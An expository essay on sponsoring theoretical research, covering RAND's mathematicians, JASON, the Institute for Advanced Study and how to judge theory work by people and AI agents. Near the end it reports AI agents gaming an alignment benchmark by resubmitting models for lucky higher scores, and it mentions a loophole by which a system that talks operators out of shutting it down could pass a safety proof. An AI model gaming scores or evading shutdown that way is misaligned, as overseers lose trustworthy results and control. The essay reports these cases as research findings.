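Williams headed mathematics, which had 12% of RAND's research budget in early 1949. By 1967 RAND had 509 professionals, and 14% of them, about 71 people, were mathematicians. Brown (1967), in *Mathematics at the RAND Corporation*, estimated that perhaps two thirds of the mathematicians worked on military, economic or social problems and did not write for mathematical journals. That leaves about 24 people producing new mathematics.

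RAND organized its departments by academic discipline, which made it easy for people to move to and from universities. But it assembled many of its project teams from several departments. Williams planned the building that RAND moved into in 1953 so that people from different fields would keep meeting in the corridors. Many staff members first came as summer consultants. Richard Bellman, for example, spent a couple of summers at RAND before giving up a tenured post at Stanford to join full time in 1952.

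The mathematicians could publish much of their work openly, since a theorem about dividing up scarce resources need not reveal what the resources are. George Dantzig wrote more than 70 memoranda and papers at RAND, and almost 50 appeared in open journals. Through 1962, Bellman produced about 75 unclassified memoranda and 250 papers, most of which he also published.

RAND's nuclear physicists worked under the same management as its mathematicians, but the broad military contract helped them little because they needed secrets controlled by the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission became their main sponsor after 1950, and its security rules eventually isolated them from the rest of RAND.

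The contract did not protect individuals either. Bellman had serious trouble keeping a security clearance, and some colleagues avoided him while the case continued. Hounshell notes that they may have suspected he was a communist or heard that he had given the FBI the names of communists he knew.

### What the mathematicians produced

*Linear programming* finds the best value of a quantity, such as cost or output, when the quantity and the limits on the choices are all linear formulas. Suppose a planner wants to make x + y as large as possible, where x and y cannot be negative and neither 2x + y nor x + 2y can exceed 1. The permitted choices form a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (½, 0), (0, ½) and (⅓, ⅓). One of the corners always gives the best value, which here is ⅔ at (⅓, ⅓).

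A problem with ten variables and twenty limits has 184,756 sets of ten limits that might define a corner. Brown gave the figure as 22 million, which seems to be a slip. Dantzig's simplex method starts at one corner, moves along an edge that improves the result, and stops when no edge does. Brown expected it to need perhaps forty or fifty steps for a problem of this size. Dantzig had developed the method at the Pentagon before he moved to RAND in 1952, but RAND's staff extended it, wrote much of the early software, and made RAND the world center of the subject for a decade.

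Bellman's *dynamic programming* solves a problem in stages and saves the answer to each stage. Suppose an air force has 100 spare engines to divide among ten bases and knows the benefit gₖ(x) of sending x engines to base k. There are about 4.3 trillion ways to divide them, so a computer that checked a thousand a second would need 135 years to check them all.

Let fₖ(y) be the greatest benefit from dividing y engines among the first k bases. For one base, f₁(y) = g₁(y). After that,

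fₖ(y) = the maximum over x from 0 to y of [gₖ(x) + fₖ₋₁(y − x)].

The computer tries every possible number of engines for the newest base and looks up the best way to use the rest. This takes about 46,000 sums, which the same machine would finish in 46 seconds. The method works because the best use of the remaining engines doesn't depend on how the earlier choice was made.

Another general result came from studying railways. In 1955 the RAND mathematician Theodore Harris and a retired general, F. S. Ross, were estimating how much traffic the Soviet rail network could carry. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson, also at RAND, took up the problem and proved that in any network whose links have limited capacity, the greatest possible flow between two points equals the smallest total capacity whose removal would disconnect them. The same calculation can therefore be used to find how much freight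 a railway can carry and which lines an enemy would bomb to stop it.

RAND's mathematicians expected most from *game theory*, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In Brown's example, a boy raids either an apple orchard or a melon patch, and a farmer can guard only one. Unguarded apples are worth 1 to the boy and unguarded melons 3. If the farmer guards the apples with probability p, the boy can expect 1 − p from the orchard and 3p from the melons. The two are equal when p = ¼, so a farmer who guards the melons three nights in four holds the boy to an average of ¾. The boy can guarantee himself the same ¾ by going for the apples three nights in four. John von Neumann had proved in 1928 that the two guarantees always match in a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

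An all-out nuclear exchange looked like a game between two players with completely opposed interests, but most conflicts involve more than two players or give them some interests in common. Lloyd Shapley made a lasting advance on games with many players. When several people produce something together, Shapley's rule gives each person what they add when they join, averaged over every order in which the group could assemble. Suppose Ann has a left glove, Bob and Carl each have a right glove, and only a pair is worth anything. Ann completes the first pair in four of the six possible orders, and Bob and Carl do so in one each, so Ann gets two thirds of the value and the others get a sixth each. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies a short list of conditions for a fair division.

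RAND's work on game theory was important mathematics, but it did little for nuclear strategy. Charles Hitch, who headed RAND's economics department, said that for RAND's purposes game theory had been "quite disappointing". Real conflicts had too many moves, and the players learned, changed in number and sometimes behaved irrationally.

Paxson's attempt at a complete analysis of a bombing campaign went worse. His team compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs to find the one that would do the most damage per dollar in a single strike. They recommended large numbers of cheap, old-fashioned aircraft, which Air Force pilots hated, and they ignored the shortage of material for atomic bombs. RAND's researchers could calculate the best plan only after deciding exactly what "best" meant, a difficulty they came to call the "specification problem". A second large study, on air defense,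 also failed to produce a general theory. In 1951 RAND gave up on finding a general theory and turned to narrower questions, with much more success. The Air Force kept paying throughout, but it might not have if it had been buying one study at a time.

### Arrow and the preferences of a country

Kenneth Arrow, a young economist looking for a dissertation topic, spent the summer of 1948 at RAND. RAND wanted to use game theory with the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe as players. The theory requires each player to have a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number expressing how much the player wants it. Helmer, who had trained as a philosopher, told Arrow that this requirement bothered him. A country consists of many people who want different things, so it was unclear where its utility function would come from.

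Arrow replied that the economist Abram Bergson had already dealt with this, and Helmer asked for a written explanation. Arrow found the problem much harder than he had thought. Suppose a country can arm, negotiate or wait, and three equally large groups of citizens rank the options as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Arm | Negotiate | Wait |
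| Group B | Negotiate | Wait | Arm |
| Group C | Wait | Arm | Negotiate |

If two of a country's three groups prefer arming to negotiating, two prefer negotiating to waiting, and two prefer waiting to arming, majority voting cannot produce a consistent ranking, because each option loses to another. The Marquis de Condorcet had noticed this problem in the eighteenth century, and Arrow asked whether some other rule would do better.

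Arrow wanted a rule that always produces a consistent ranking for a country, whatever its citizens' own rankings are. If every citizen prefers one option to another, the country must too. The country's ranking of two options must depend only on how citizens rank those two, and no single citizen's preferences may always override everyone else's. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all these conditions.

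To see why, call a group *decisive* if the country always adopts a preference that all the group's members share. The whole population is decisive, by the unanimity condition. Take any decisive group, divide it into A and B, and let C be everyone else, with the rankings in the table. A and B both prefer negotiating to waiting, so the country does too. If the country also prefers arming to waiting, it has sided with A against everyone else. If it doesn't, it ranks waiting at least as high as arming, so it must rank negotiating above arming, which only B prefers. Either A or B has therefore prevailed alone on one pair of options, and Arrow's conditions imply that such a group is decisive on every pair. Dividing each new decisive group in the same way eventually leaves one person, a dictator.

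A country can still have consistent goals if its citizens' opinions are similar enough, but a strategist can't assume it does. Arrow finished the work as a RAND memorandum in July 1949. It also became his doctoral dissertation and, in 1951, the book *Social Choice and Individual Values*, which helped him win a Nobel Prize.

Arrow's work gave the Air Force a reason to distrust one way of making strategy, but no new strategy. An officer checking for a usable model of Soviet-American relations would have had to record a failure, but RAND's contract didn't require anyone to check. Helmer's question was worth answering because he had run into it while trying to apply a theory.

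### Bellman's story about the name

In a famous account in his autobiography, *Eye of the Hurricane* (1984), Bellman says that in the autumn of 1950 he wanted a name for his method that would hide its mathematical nature from his sponsor. He recalls that Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, hated the word "research", and he supposed that Wilson would like "mathematical" even less. He chose "dynamic programming" because he thought even a congressman could not object to it.

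The dates rule out Bellman's story that he chose the name "dynamic programming" because of Wilson. Wilson was running General Motors in 1950 and did not become Secretary of Defense until January 1953. INFORMS dates RAND's first report on dynamic programming to 1953, which would make the story just possible, but Bellman had already published *On the Theory of Dynamic Programming* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 1952. He may have been glad of the name later and confused the order of events, since Wilson did scorn basic research.

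The name "dynamic programming" also has a simpler explanation. "Programming" was already a military word for planning, and Dantzig's "linear programming" was becoming well known. The control theorist Harold Kushner recalled Bellman saying that he had added "dynamic" to outdo Dantzig. RAND was not hiding much, since its Mathematics Department had an eighth of the research budget and the word "research" was part of RAND's own name. The story is therefore poor evidence that theorists under a broad contract had to disguise their work.

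### Summer visitors and JASON

RAND got much of its best theory from people who worked there only part of the year. Von Neumann advised it while working mainly in Princeton. Arrow returned for a second summer in 1949. Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology spent several summers there in the 1950s and, with RAND's Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, wrote some of the first artificial intelligence programs. In 1949 RAND also hired the Cowles Commission, a group of mathematical economists in Chicago, to study the theory of resource allocation. This gave the economists a reason to think about RAND's problems all year.

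A summer visit lets an organization try out a theorist without hiring them permanently, and the theorist can keep working on an unfinished problem after returning home. But visitors need permanent staff who can tell them what is puzzling. Arrow, for example, might never have started on his theorem if Helmer had not been there to ask him the question that led to it.

JASON is a group of a few dozen academics, originally physicists, who have advised the US government part-time since 1960. It has no permanent staff. Members keep their university jobs and spend about six weeks together each summer on questions from government agencies. Most have security clearances. In 1982, for example, the physicist William Happer proposed using a laser to make sodium atoms glow high in the atmosphere. A telescope could use the glow as an artificial star to measure and correct the blurring caused by the air.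 The Air Force kept the idea secret for almost a decade, and astronomers now use it widely.

JASON's members choose their own successors. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, stopped funding the group because it refused to admit three people DARPA had picked. Another Pentagon office soon took over the funding.

In March 2019 the Pentagon decided not to renew its contract with MITRE, the nonprofit that manages JASON. Other agencies ordered their studies through the same contract, so the decision threatened the whole group. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, provided a temporary contract in April, and that December Congress directed the Secretary of Defense to seek JASON's advice again. JASON survived and completed a report on research security for the National Science Foundation in 2024. Its members could wait for a new sponsor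 because universities paid their salaries, whereas a full-time group would probably have started to break up within months.

### The 1960s

RAND came close to losing its contract in 1962. Congress wanted the Air Force to spend less on consultants, and Air Force Secretary Eugene Zuckert tried to rein RAND in. Collbohm answered that the Air Force could give RAND what it wanted or close it immediately. Zuckert's deputy reported that he had accepted the old terms "with a gun at our head". The threat worked because the Air Force had come to depend on RAND, but it must have strained relations.

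RAND's success elsewhere in the Pentagon did more damage to its relations with the Air Force. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, hired Hitch and several other RAND researchers and used their methods, some of which the Air Force had rejected, to examine what the armed services wanted to buy. His office also paid for a growing amount of RAND research. A second sponsor normally makes a research group safer, but this one had authority over the Air Force, and the research it paid for often contradicted the Air Force's position. David Jardini, a historian whose 1996 dissertation used RAND's archives, found that this alienated the Air Force, which began to build its own staff of analysts.

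On July 14, 1966, RAND's trustees decided to take up social policy as well as military research. Its analysts were soon studying housing, health care and the New York fire department. Some of this work was mathematically good, and in 1974 a RAND paper on moving fire engines into stations left empty during large fires won a major prize in operations research. But the work applied methods that RAND already had, and city governments had less reason to pay for new ones than the Air Force had had in 1948.

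The theorists were leaving too. Dantzig went to Berkeley in 1960, Newell to Carnegie in 1961 and Bellman to the University of Southern California in 1965. The new policy can't explain departures that came before it. RAND had helped make their subjects respectable, and universities now wanted professors who could teach them. In 1967 Brown told high school teachers that a model university curriculum in applied mathematics included linear programming, dynamic programming and game theory. He credited much of the curriculum to RAND's "small band of mathematicians", which is too generous, since von Neumann and Dantzig had done founding work elsewhere. But most of the work in the books he recommended on those subjects was at least five years old.

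While he was chairman, Stanton thought a group of very bright people would inevitably offend the military or some other part of the government, so he wanted RAND to have enough money in the bank to run for a year without government funding. He asked the Pentagon for a little extra on each job to build this reserve, and he recalled that the Secretary of the Air Force was not enthusiastic. An alignment group with a similar contract would need such a reserve from the start, because a sponsor has little reason to pay for one later.

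## The Institute for Advanced Study: theorists free of a sponsor's problems

Frank Stanton wanted RAND to have enough savings to last a year without government money. The Institute for Advanced Study could pay its professors indefinitely from its own investments, and nobody could tell them what to work on. Its history is the best available evidence of what theorists do with complete freedom. The Institute also had one large practical project, a computer that John von Neumann built there, mostly with military money.

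### Flexner's argument

In late 1929 two advisers to Louis Bamberger and Caroline Fuld asked Abraham Flexner about founding a medical school in Newark. Flexner, who had written a famous report on American medical schools, told them that Newark had neither a university nor a suitable hospital. According to Stern's *A History of the Institute for Advanced Study, 1930-1950*, which the Institute commissioned, he then described his own dream of a university for advanced scholars only. He became the Institute's first director.

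Flexner made his case for leaving theorists alone in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (Flexner, 1939), published near the end of his time in charge. He had once asked George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, to name the most useful worker in science, and Eastman chose the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi. Flexner replied that Marconi's share in radio was negligible. James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the theory by 1865, and Heinrich Hertz had detected the waves in 1887 and 1888, both without any practical aim.

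Flexner claimed that nobody can tell in advance which theories will be useful, not that most of them will be. In 1924 and 1925 Einstein described how an ideal gas would behave near absolute zero, where every known gas has already become a liquid. An administrator cutting projects that seemed useless in 1925 would have cut this one. Physicists largely ignored the work until the late 1930s, when it helped explain why liquid helium flows so easily.

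Flexner concluded that administrators should choose able people and leave them alone. He admitted that this would waste money and support "some harmless cranks", but he thought the successes would more than outweigh the failures. If one theorist in 50 produces something worth 100 careers' pay, a sponsor who can't tell which one it will be should still pay all 50.

Flexner's essay describes only successes, so readers can't tell from it how often undirected research proves useful. He also understates his scientists' practical work. Maxwell, for example, helped establish a standard unit of electrical resistance, which telegraph engineers needed. A more serious problem is that these scientists did not work in places like the Institute. Michael Faraday directed a laboratory, Hertz was an experimenter, and Paul Ehrlich was a student in a dissecting room when his professor let him play with dyes.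 Their careers support letting scientists choose their own problems, but not separating them from students and experiments. Flexner himself mentions that Louis Pasteur developed general theories from the problems of brewers and winegrowers.

About 30 years passed between Maxwell's theory and Marconi's first radio signals, longer than a sponsor with a deadline could wait. Flexner hoped for useful results but refused to promise any.

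### What the endowment paid for

A Harvard professor who had won a stipend to visit asked Flexner what the duties were. Flexner answered, "You have no duties—only opportunities." The permanent professors worked on whatever they liked. Members, who usually came for about a year, had the same freedom and could work with a professor or alone.

According to Stern, Bamberger and Fuld gave $16,462,355 in all, roughly half of it in their wills. By 1951 the Institute's investments were worth about $21 million and earned $848,000 a year, or 4%. Walter Stewart, one of its economists, estimated in 1947 that each additional professor required an endowment of $500,000. At 4%, that yields $20,000 a year, and the highest salary was $15,000. By Stewart's estimate, $21 million could have supported 42 professors, with nothing left for visitors, a library or heating. The Institute therefore had to keep to a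 few subjects, as The Harvard Crimson's *The Institute Frontier of Learning* (1957) explained.

The Institute's endowment did not fully protect its theorists from their sponsor, Bamberger, because he still decided when to add to it. At the end of 1943, the director warned him that without more money the Institute would have to make serious cuts in 1945. The trustees had just decided that professors should retire at 65, but Bamberger overruled them for Einstein and the mathematician Oswald Veblen, and paid the extra $7,000 a year needed to keep each man on full salary. Flexner, by then retired, complained that this kept out younger mathematicians.

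After Bamberger died in 1944, professors and trustees argued about who should choose new professors and which subjects to hire in. One trustee, Herbert Maass, felt like a shopper deciding between asparagus and spinach. A parent program's needs would have given the Institute some basis for choosing. Flexner had boasted in 1939 that the Institute had no faculty meetings or committees, but within six years it had many of each.

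### A computer among the theorists

Von Neumann had been a professor at the Institute since 1933. During the war he consulted at Los Alamos, where he saw how much calculation a weapon required. From 1944 he also advised the group at the University of Pennsylvania that was building ENIAC, an early electronic computer, for the Army. ENIAC's operators had to reconnect cables for each new problem, which could take two days or more. In a June 1945 report, von Neumann described a machine that would store its instructions in the same memory as its numbers, so that operators could change the problem by loading a new program. The Pennsylvania engineers had developed part of this idea, but only von Neumann's name was on the report.

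Later that year von Neumann proposed building such a machine at the Institute. Invention & Technology's *How Von Neumann Showed The Way* compares this to offering to install a radar station in St. Peter's Basilica. Some of the professors objected because the Institute existed for theory. But the University of Chicago had offered him an institute of applied mathematics, and MIT the chairmanship of its mathematics department. His colleagues gave in to keep him, and told themselves that a computer might be useful in research.

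He also had allies in Veblen and Frank Aydelotte, who had succeeded Flexner as director. Both welcomed the computer. Veblen had helped organize the Institute and was its first professor, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *An early history of computing at Princeton*. A less famous theorist with the same idea would probably have failed, even at a place that promised everyone complete freedom.

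The Institute contributed some money, staff and a building. Most of the funding came from the Army, the Office of Naval Research and the Atomic Energy Commission, according to the Institute's *Finding Aid for Director's Office*, a catalogue of the project's administrative files. The electronics company RCA helped with the engineering but gave no money. Von Neumann had few other sponsors to ask, because the armed services paid for most computer development in this period, according to *Military Roots*, a chapter on the computer's early history.

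The catalogue lists five numbered Army contracts between 1947 and 1957 and Navy contracts from 1947 to 1960, but not their amounts. A personal web page, *IAS Machine (Institute for Advanced Study Computer)*, puts the whole budget at under $1 million, but this is only a rough guide.

The computer project relied on renewable contracts, although the Institute itself relied on its endowment, and the project's sponsors could follow quite small decisions. When Jule Charney (1952), who led the project's weather research, raised one worker's salary to $5,500 a year, he sent copies of the letter to von Neumann, to J. Robert Oppenheimer, by then the Institute's director, and apparently to an official at the Office of Naval Research.

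Construction of the computer started in the boiler room of the main building and later moved to a separate building across the grounds. Julian Bigelow, the chief engineer, recalled that von Neumann often had only a vague idea of how to achieve something technically. Bigelow would think it over and come back with an experimental circuit for his group to test. The finished machine had 2,300 vacuum tubes, compared with nearly 18,000 in ENIAC. According to Estrin's *A Description of the Electronic Computer at the Institute for Advanced Studies*, it solved its first major problem at the beginning of 1952. The Institute dedicated it that June.

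### Weather, weapons and prime numbers

Charney's group wanted to forecast the weather by calculation. The method divides a map into squares, uses the laws of motion to calculate how conditions in each square will change over a short time, and repeats the calculation from the new conditions. Each time step must be shorter than the time a wave takes to cross one square, or errors grow until they ruin the forecast. Some atmospheric waves hardly affect the weather but travel at about 300 meters a second, crossing a 300-kilometer square in 17 minutes. Charney had found simpler equations that leave these waves out. If the fastest remaining pattern moves at 30 meters a second, the steps can be nearly three hours long, and the computer needs only a tenth as many.

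The group made its first forecasts in 1950 on ENIAC, because the Institute's machine wasn't ready, and the US government began issuing routine computer forecasts in 1955. The theoretical advance was of little use without a machine. Expectations were sometimes much too high. Small errors in the starting measurements spoil a detailed forecast within about two weeks, but the Harvard Crimson's *Institute For Advanced Study Frees Scholar From Class, Tests, Students* (1953) reported that the project aimed at accurate forecasts "perhaps two years in advance".

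The machine also ran a calculation for the hydrogen bomb, day and night for 60 days, while engineers stood by to keep it working. Bigelow dated this to the summer of 1950, but the Institute for Advanced Study catalogue dates the first calculations to the summer of 1951, so he was probably off by a year. In 1950 Ulam and Everett were still checking Teller's hydrogen bomb work without such a machine.

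Pure mathematics also benefited a little. In the nineteenth century Ernst Kummer had used a formula to sort 45 prime numbers into three classes, and he guessed that the classes would keep the proportions 3:2:1. The Institute's computer tested 611 primes in six hours, performing 20 million multiplications. The proportions were now closer to equal, which was evidence against Kummer's guess but did not settle the question, although the Harvard Crimson wrote that the machine had found the answer. In 1979 two mathematicians proved that the proportions approach equality as more primes are included.

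### Why the Institute gave up computing

Von Neumann left in 1955 to join the Atomic Energy Commission. He was diagnosed with cancer that summer and died early in 1957. No other professor took over, and the Institute abandoned computer research. Its computer ran until 1960, used mainly by Princeton University in its last years. The room where construction had started was later used to store stationery.

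The decision to end the computer project was a natural result of how the Institute worked, though Invention & Technology calls it ill-considered. Von Neumann had been free to start the project without his colleagues having to take any interest in it. They had accepted the computer mainly to keep him, and to continue the project they would probably have had to appoint a professor in a subject most of them did not consider theirs. The engineers wanted to continue but had no vote.

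The Institute had already lost its economists in a similar way. Winfield Riefler wanted a few assistants to collect data on banking and finance, but the Institute had no money for them, so he did this research through the National Bureau of Economic Research. Many of the other professors thought economists were "men of affairs" who did not belong at the Institute. Riefler left for the Federal Reserve in 1948, and Oppenheimer let economics lapse. The Bureau later reported that banks, universities and government agencies made heavy use of its finance studies. Stern is openly critical of the mathematicians and may be unfair to them. Still, both episodes suggest that when theorists control appointments, colleagues who need assistants or equipment tend not to stay.

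The Institute gained a good deal from the computer project while it lasted. It kept von Neumann for another ten years and had one of the world's best groups of meteorologists. The pure mathematician Deane Montgomery helped write one of the project's first reports, on solving large systems of linear equations, according to the report list in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Electronic Computer Project*. Computer History Wiki's *IAS computer* records that many early computers in the United States and abroad were copies of the machine. The engineers and their military sponsors do not seem to have driven theorists away. In 1948, during construction, Oppenheimer expected 60% more members in mathematics and physics the following year.

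The Institute lost its lead in a new science. Isolation can't be the whole explanation, because the University of Pennsylvania had an engineering school and lost its lead too. ENIAC's inventors left the university after it demanded that they sign away their patent rights.

The success of von Neumann's computer project at the Institute is poor evidence for keeping theorists away from a sponsor's problems, because he got the idea from the Army's computer and many of the problems from weapons work. Flexner's institute did give him a secure post and the standing to insist on the project, and Dijkgraaf, a later director, credits Flexner with unintentionally enabling the digital revolution.

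### Do free theorists run out of ideas?

Feynman saw the Institute's professors when he was a student in Princeton, and he felt sorry for them. In his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* he writes that everyone has long periods without ideas. A university scientist can at least teach during these periods, while someone paid only to think feels guilty and gets depressed. The ideas still don't come, because there are no experimenters to talk to and no students asking questions. Students' questions had often led Feynman back to problems he had dropped.

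Hamming said more bluntly in his 1986 talk, *You and Your Research*, that the Institute's scientists were "superb before they got there and were only good afterwards." He attributed this partly to fame, arguing that people who have had one great success want to work only on great problems and neglect the small ones that grow into great ones.

These are impressions, and regression to the mean is a simpler explanation for Hamming's. The Institute hired people whose recent work had been outstanding. Suppose that lasting ability and luck each account for half of the variation in what scientists achieve in a decade. Scientists whose last decade was two standard deviations above average would then, on average, be only one above it in the next. Their work would decline on average after they joined the Institute, even if the Institute had done them no harm.

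A fair test would compare the professors' work, before and after their appointments, with the work of equally eminent scientists who stayed at universities. Nobody seems to have made this comparison, for professors or for visiting members. The Institute's 1955 bibliography of its scholars' work would supply some of the data.

Individual careers give mixed evidence. Einstein spent much of his time at the Institute on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Chen Ning Yang became a professor there in 1955 and shared a Nobel Prize for a paper published the next year, but he wrote it with Tsung-Dao Lee of Columbia University while trying to explain a puzzling experimental result. Von Neumann, the most productive of all, was constantly away advising other people. Feynman may be right about what theorists need, but the Institute let them look for it elsewhere.

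### The visitors

The decline that Feynman and Hamming describe takes years, so someone who stays for only one year is at little risk. Members kept their university connections and usually went back to students and colleagues. Flexner tells of a mathematician who, ten years after finishing his doctorate, could no longer keep up with new research. After a year in Princeton, he had two papers in mind and said he expected the benefit to last five or ten years, after which he would come back.

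Some of the Institute's leaders also thought visitors mattered at least as much as professors. In a policy statement he drafted in December 1944, Veblen wrote that the Institute's success depended as much on its influence on temporary members as on its professors' discoveries. Oppenheimer wanted fewer permanent posts and more visits of a semester or a year, and a magazine quoted him as calling the Institute "an intellectual hotel". The permanent professors later asked him to discourage further articles about it.

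The evidence that visitors benefited is no better than the evidence that professors declined, since Flexner picked his own example. Visitors came partly because of the professors, so an institute would still need some permanent staff. But a visit commits an institute to only a year's stipend, while a professorship, by Stewart's estimate, tied up half a million dollars for decades. The founders of an endowed institute for alignment could therefore correct early mistakes much more cheaply by starting mostly with visitors.

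## Judging theoretical work, including work by AI agents

An institute that starts with one-year visitors can correct its mistakes cheaply, but first it has to recognize them. A group looking for the right definition of a problem may have nothing to show for years, whether or not it is on the right track. Suppose a sponsor thinks the odds are even. A group on the right track has a 10% chance of finishing each year, and a group on the wrong track never finishes. After three years without a result, the probability that the group is on the right track is still

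0.9³ / (0.9³ + 1) = 42%.

After ten years it is 26%. Auditors who arrive after three years, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes for its national center, would therefore learn little from a lack of results and would have to examine the work itself.

Counting papers or solved problems is a poor way to judge a theory group. A paper count rewards people for splitting one result into several, and it means even less now that AI systems write papers so quickly. Solved problems are harder to fake, but a group can solve many problems whose answers nobody needed. Neither count would have included Helmer's question to Arrow at RAND, which was more valuable than most answers.

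### Experts, users, predictions and proofs

Experts can judge whether a question is worth asking, but they often disagree. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had experienced AI safety researchers score research proposals. At first, two researchers preferred the same proposal only about 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Among the preferences they now held with strong confidence, agreement rose to 68%. This was agreement with a separate pair who had not heard the conversation, so the reviewers were not simply talking each other into agreement. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

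A sponsor can copy this procedure, but dropping the uncertain judgments also drops many of the hard cases. These proposals were for experiments, and reviewers probably agree even less about theory. Experts can also agree for bad reasons, such as having trained in the same place. A theory group that suggests its own reviewers will tend to suggest sympathetic ones.

Experimenters' use of a theory is better evidence, because they give up their own time to act on it. But a group can get more requests by doing quick calculations for everyone, and engineers at Bell Labs praised whoever had helped with the most urgent job. No engineer had asked for Shannon's 1948 paper. Reviewers would learn more by asking which experiments a team dropped or redesigned because of the theorists, and what the team would have done without them.

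Predictions allow a stricter test if theorists and experimenters both write theirs down before the experiment. If the theorists gave the actual outcome a probability p and the experimenters gave it q, the theorists score log₂(p/q). For example, if they repeatedly say 90% where the experimenters say 50%, they gain 0.85 each time they are right and lose 2.32 each time they are wrong. They gain an average of 0.53 per prediction if they are right nine times in ten, but lose 0.10 if they are right only seven times in ten. Theorists therefore lose points for overconfidence and gain none for repeating what the experimenters already believe.

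Theorists can still improve their score by predicting only the experiments they find easy, so someone else should choose the experiments. The test also has a serious limit in alignment, because it gives no reason to prefer either of two theories if their predictions match for every current model and differ only for systems more capable than people.

Machine-checked proofs remove most doubt about whether a theorem is true. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows. The program does not check whether the theorem is useful. It would accept a proof that people can switch off every system that meets some condition, even if the group that wrote the proof hadn't noticed that no useful system meets that condition. It would also accept a proof that defines resisting shutdown as blocking the off switch, so a system that talks its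 operators out of using the switch would count as safe.

### A correct proof of a disputed question

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents had solved one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize problems. The problem is whether a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians found a flow that does. The agents took 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026).

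If all the agents ran throughout, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take one person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. This doesn't show whether adding theorists speeds up a search, since 1,000 agents might have needed 880 hours or only 100.

A computer checked the proof, so the remaining dispute is about whether the agents solved the right problem. Their flow blows up while a smooth outside force pushes on the fluid. The prize rules allow such a force, but many experts had imagined the problem without one, Scientific American reported. A later article was headlined *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026). The agents' method relies on the force, so it was unclear in September whether anyone could extend the proof to a fluid without one. Proof-checking software could not have revealed this issue, which people who knew why they wanted the answer saw at once.

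The agents also started from a human idea. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach of using an outside force. A reviewer who counted solved problems would have given the two mathematicians no credit for it.

Three days after the announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving famous problems used to be a good measure of progress because it nearly always required a new insight. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution until students could learn it from a textbook. The medalists argue that companies now produce solutions so fast that this discussion and simplification may not happen,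 and that large numbers of true-or-false answers could leave mathematics with fewer new ideas.

Landymore (2026) reported in the online magazine Futurism that mathematicians were still trying to understand the proof two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), Henry Cohn explains why this matters even to someone who only wants to use the result. People who lack understanding can't just order answers from a mathematician or a machine, because they usually ask for the wrong thing. Cohn gives a human example, Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem about whole numbers. Even if the proof is correct, it has had little influence because other mathematicians have not been able to follow it.

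Not everyone accepts the medalists' argument. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that some mathematicians want understanding mainly in order to solve problems, and that this is as legitimate as solving problems in order to understand. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't fully digested. M. Levent Doğan, in the other response, finds it strange to blame machines for efficiently producing what universities have rewarded for decades. Lior Pachter (2026) writes in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* that mathematicians have not taken good care of their students and ideas either.

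Nguyen's point is convincing for a theorem with a clear statement, because someone can safely use the theorem without knowing the proof. The point is weaker for alignment, where the statement itself is usually in doubt. A developer who doesn't understand why a safety theorem holds may also not notice when a new system falls outside its assumptions.

### Ten alignment failures with a score

AI agents have also done well at alignment research when someone has already decided how to measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix in small open models. The faults included deception, flattery of users' opinions and following harmful instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research,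 proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. It could read the other agents' results before trying again.

In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents improved all ten scores. Their top method for each fault also worked on a test they had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

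The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues admit. The researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each fault. The best of many noisy scores is also partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of three points, the top one would appear about eight points better than it was. Success on unseen tests shows the gains were real, but their size is less certain.

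The safeguards also missed some damage. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly made a model less capable, but their instruction-following check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods lowered scores on that check, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The agents also cheated occasionally. A monitor confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

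In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on a test of behavior to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. A company could use this result immediately. But people chose the faults and built the tests, and Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimize until someone devises a test for a fault.

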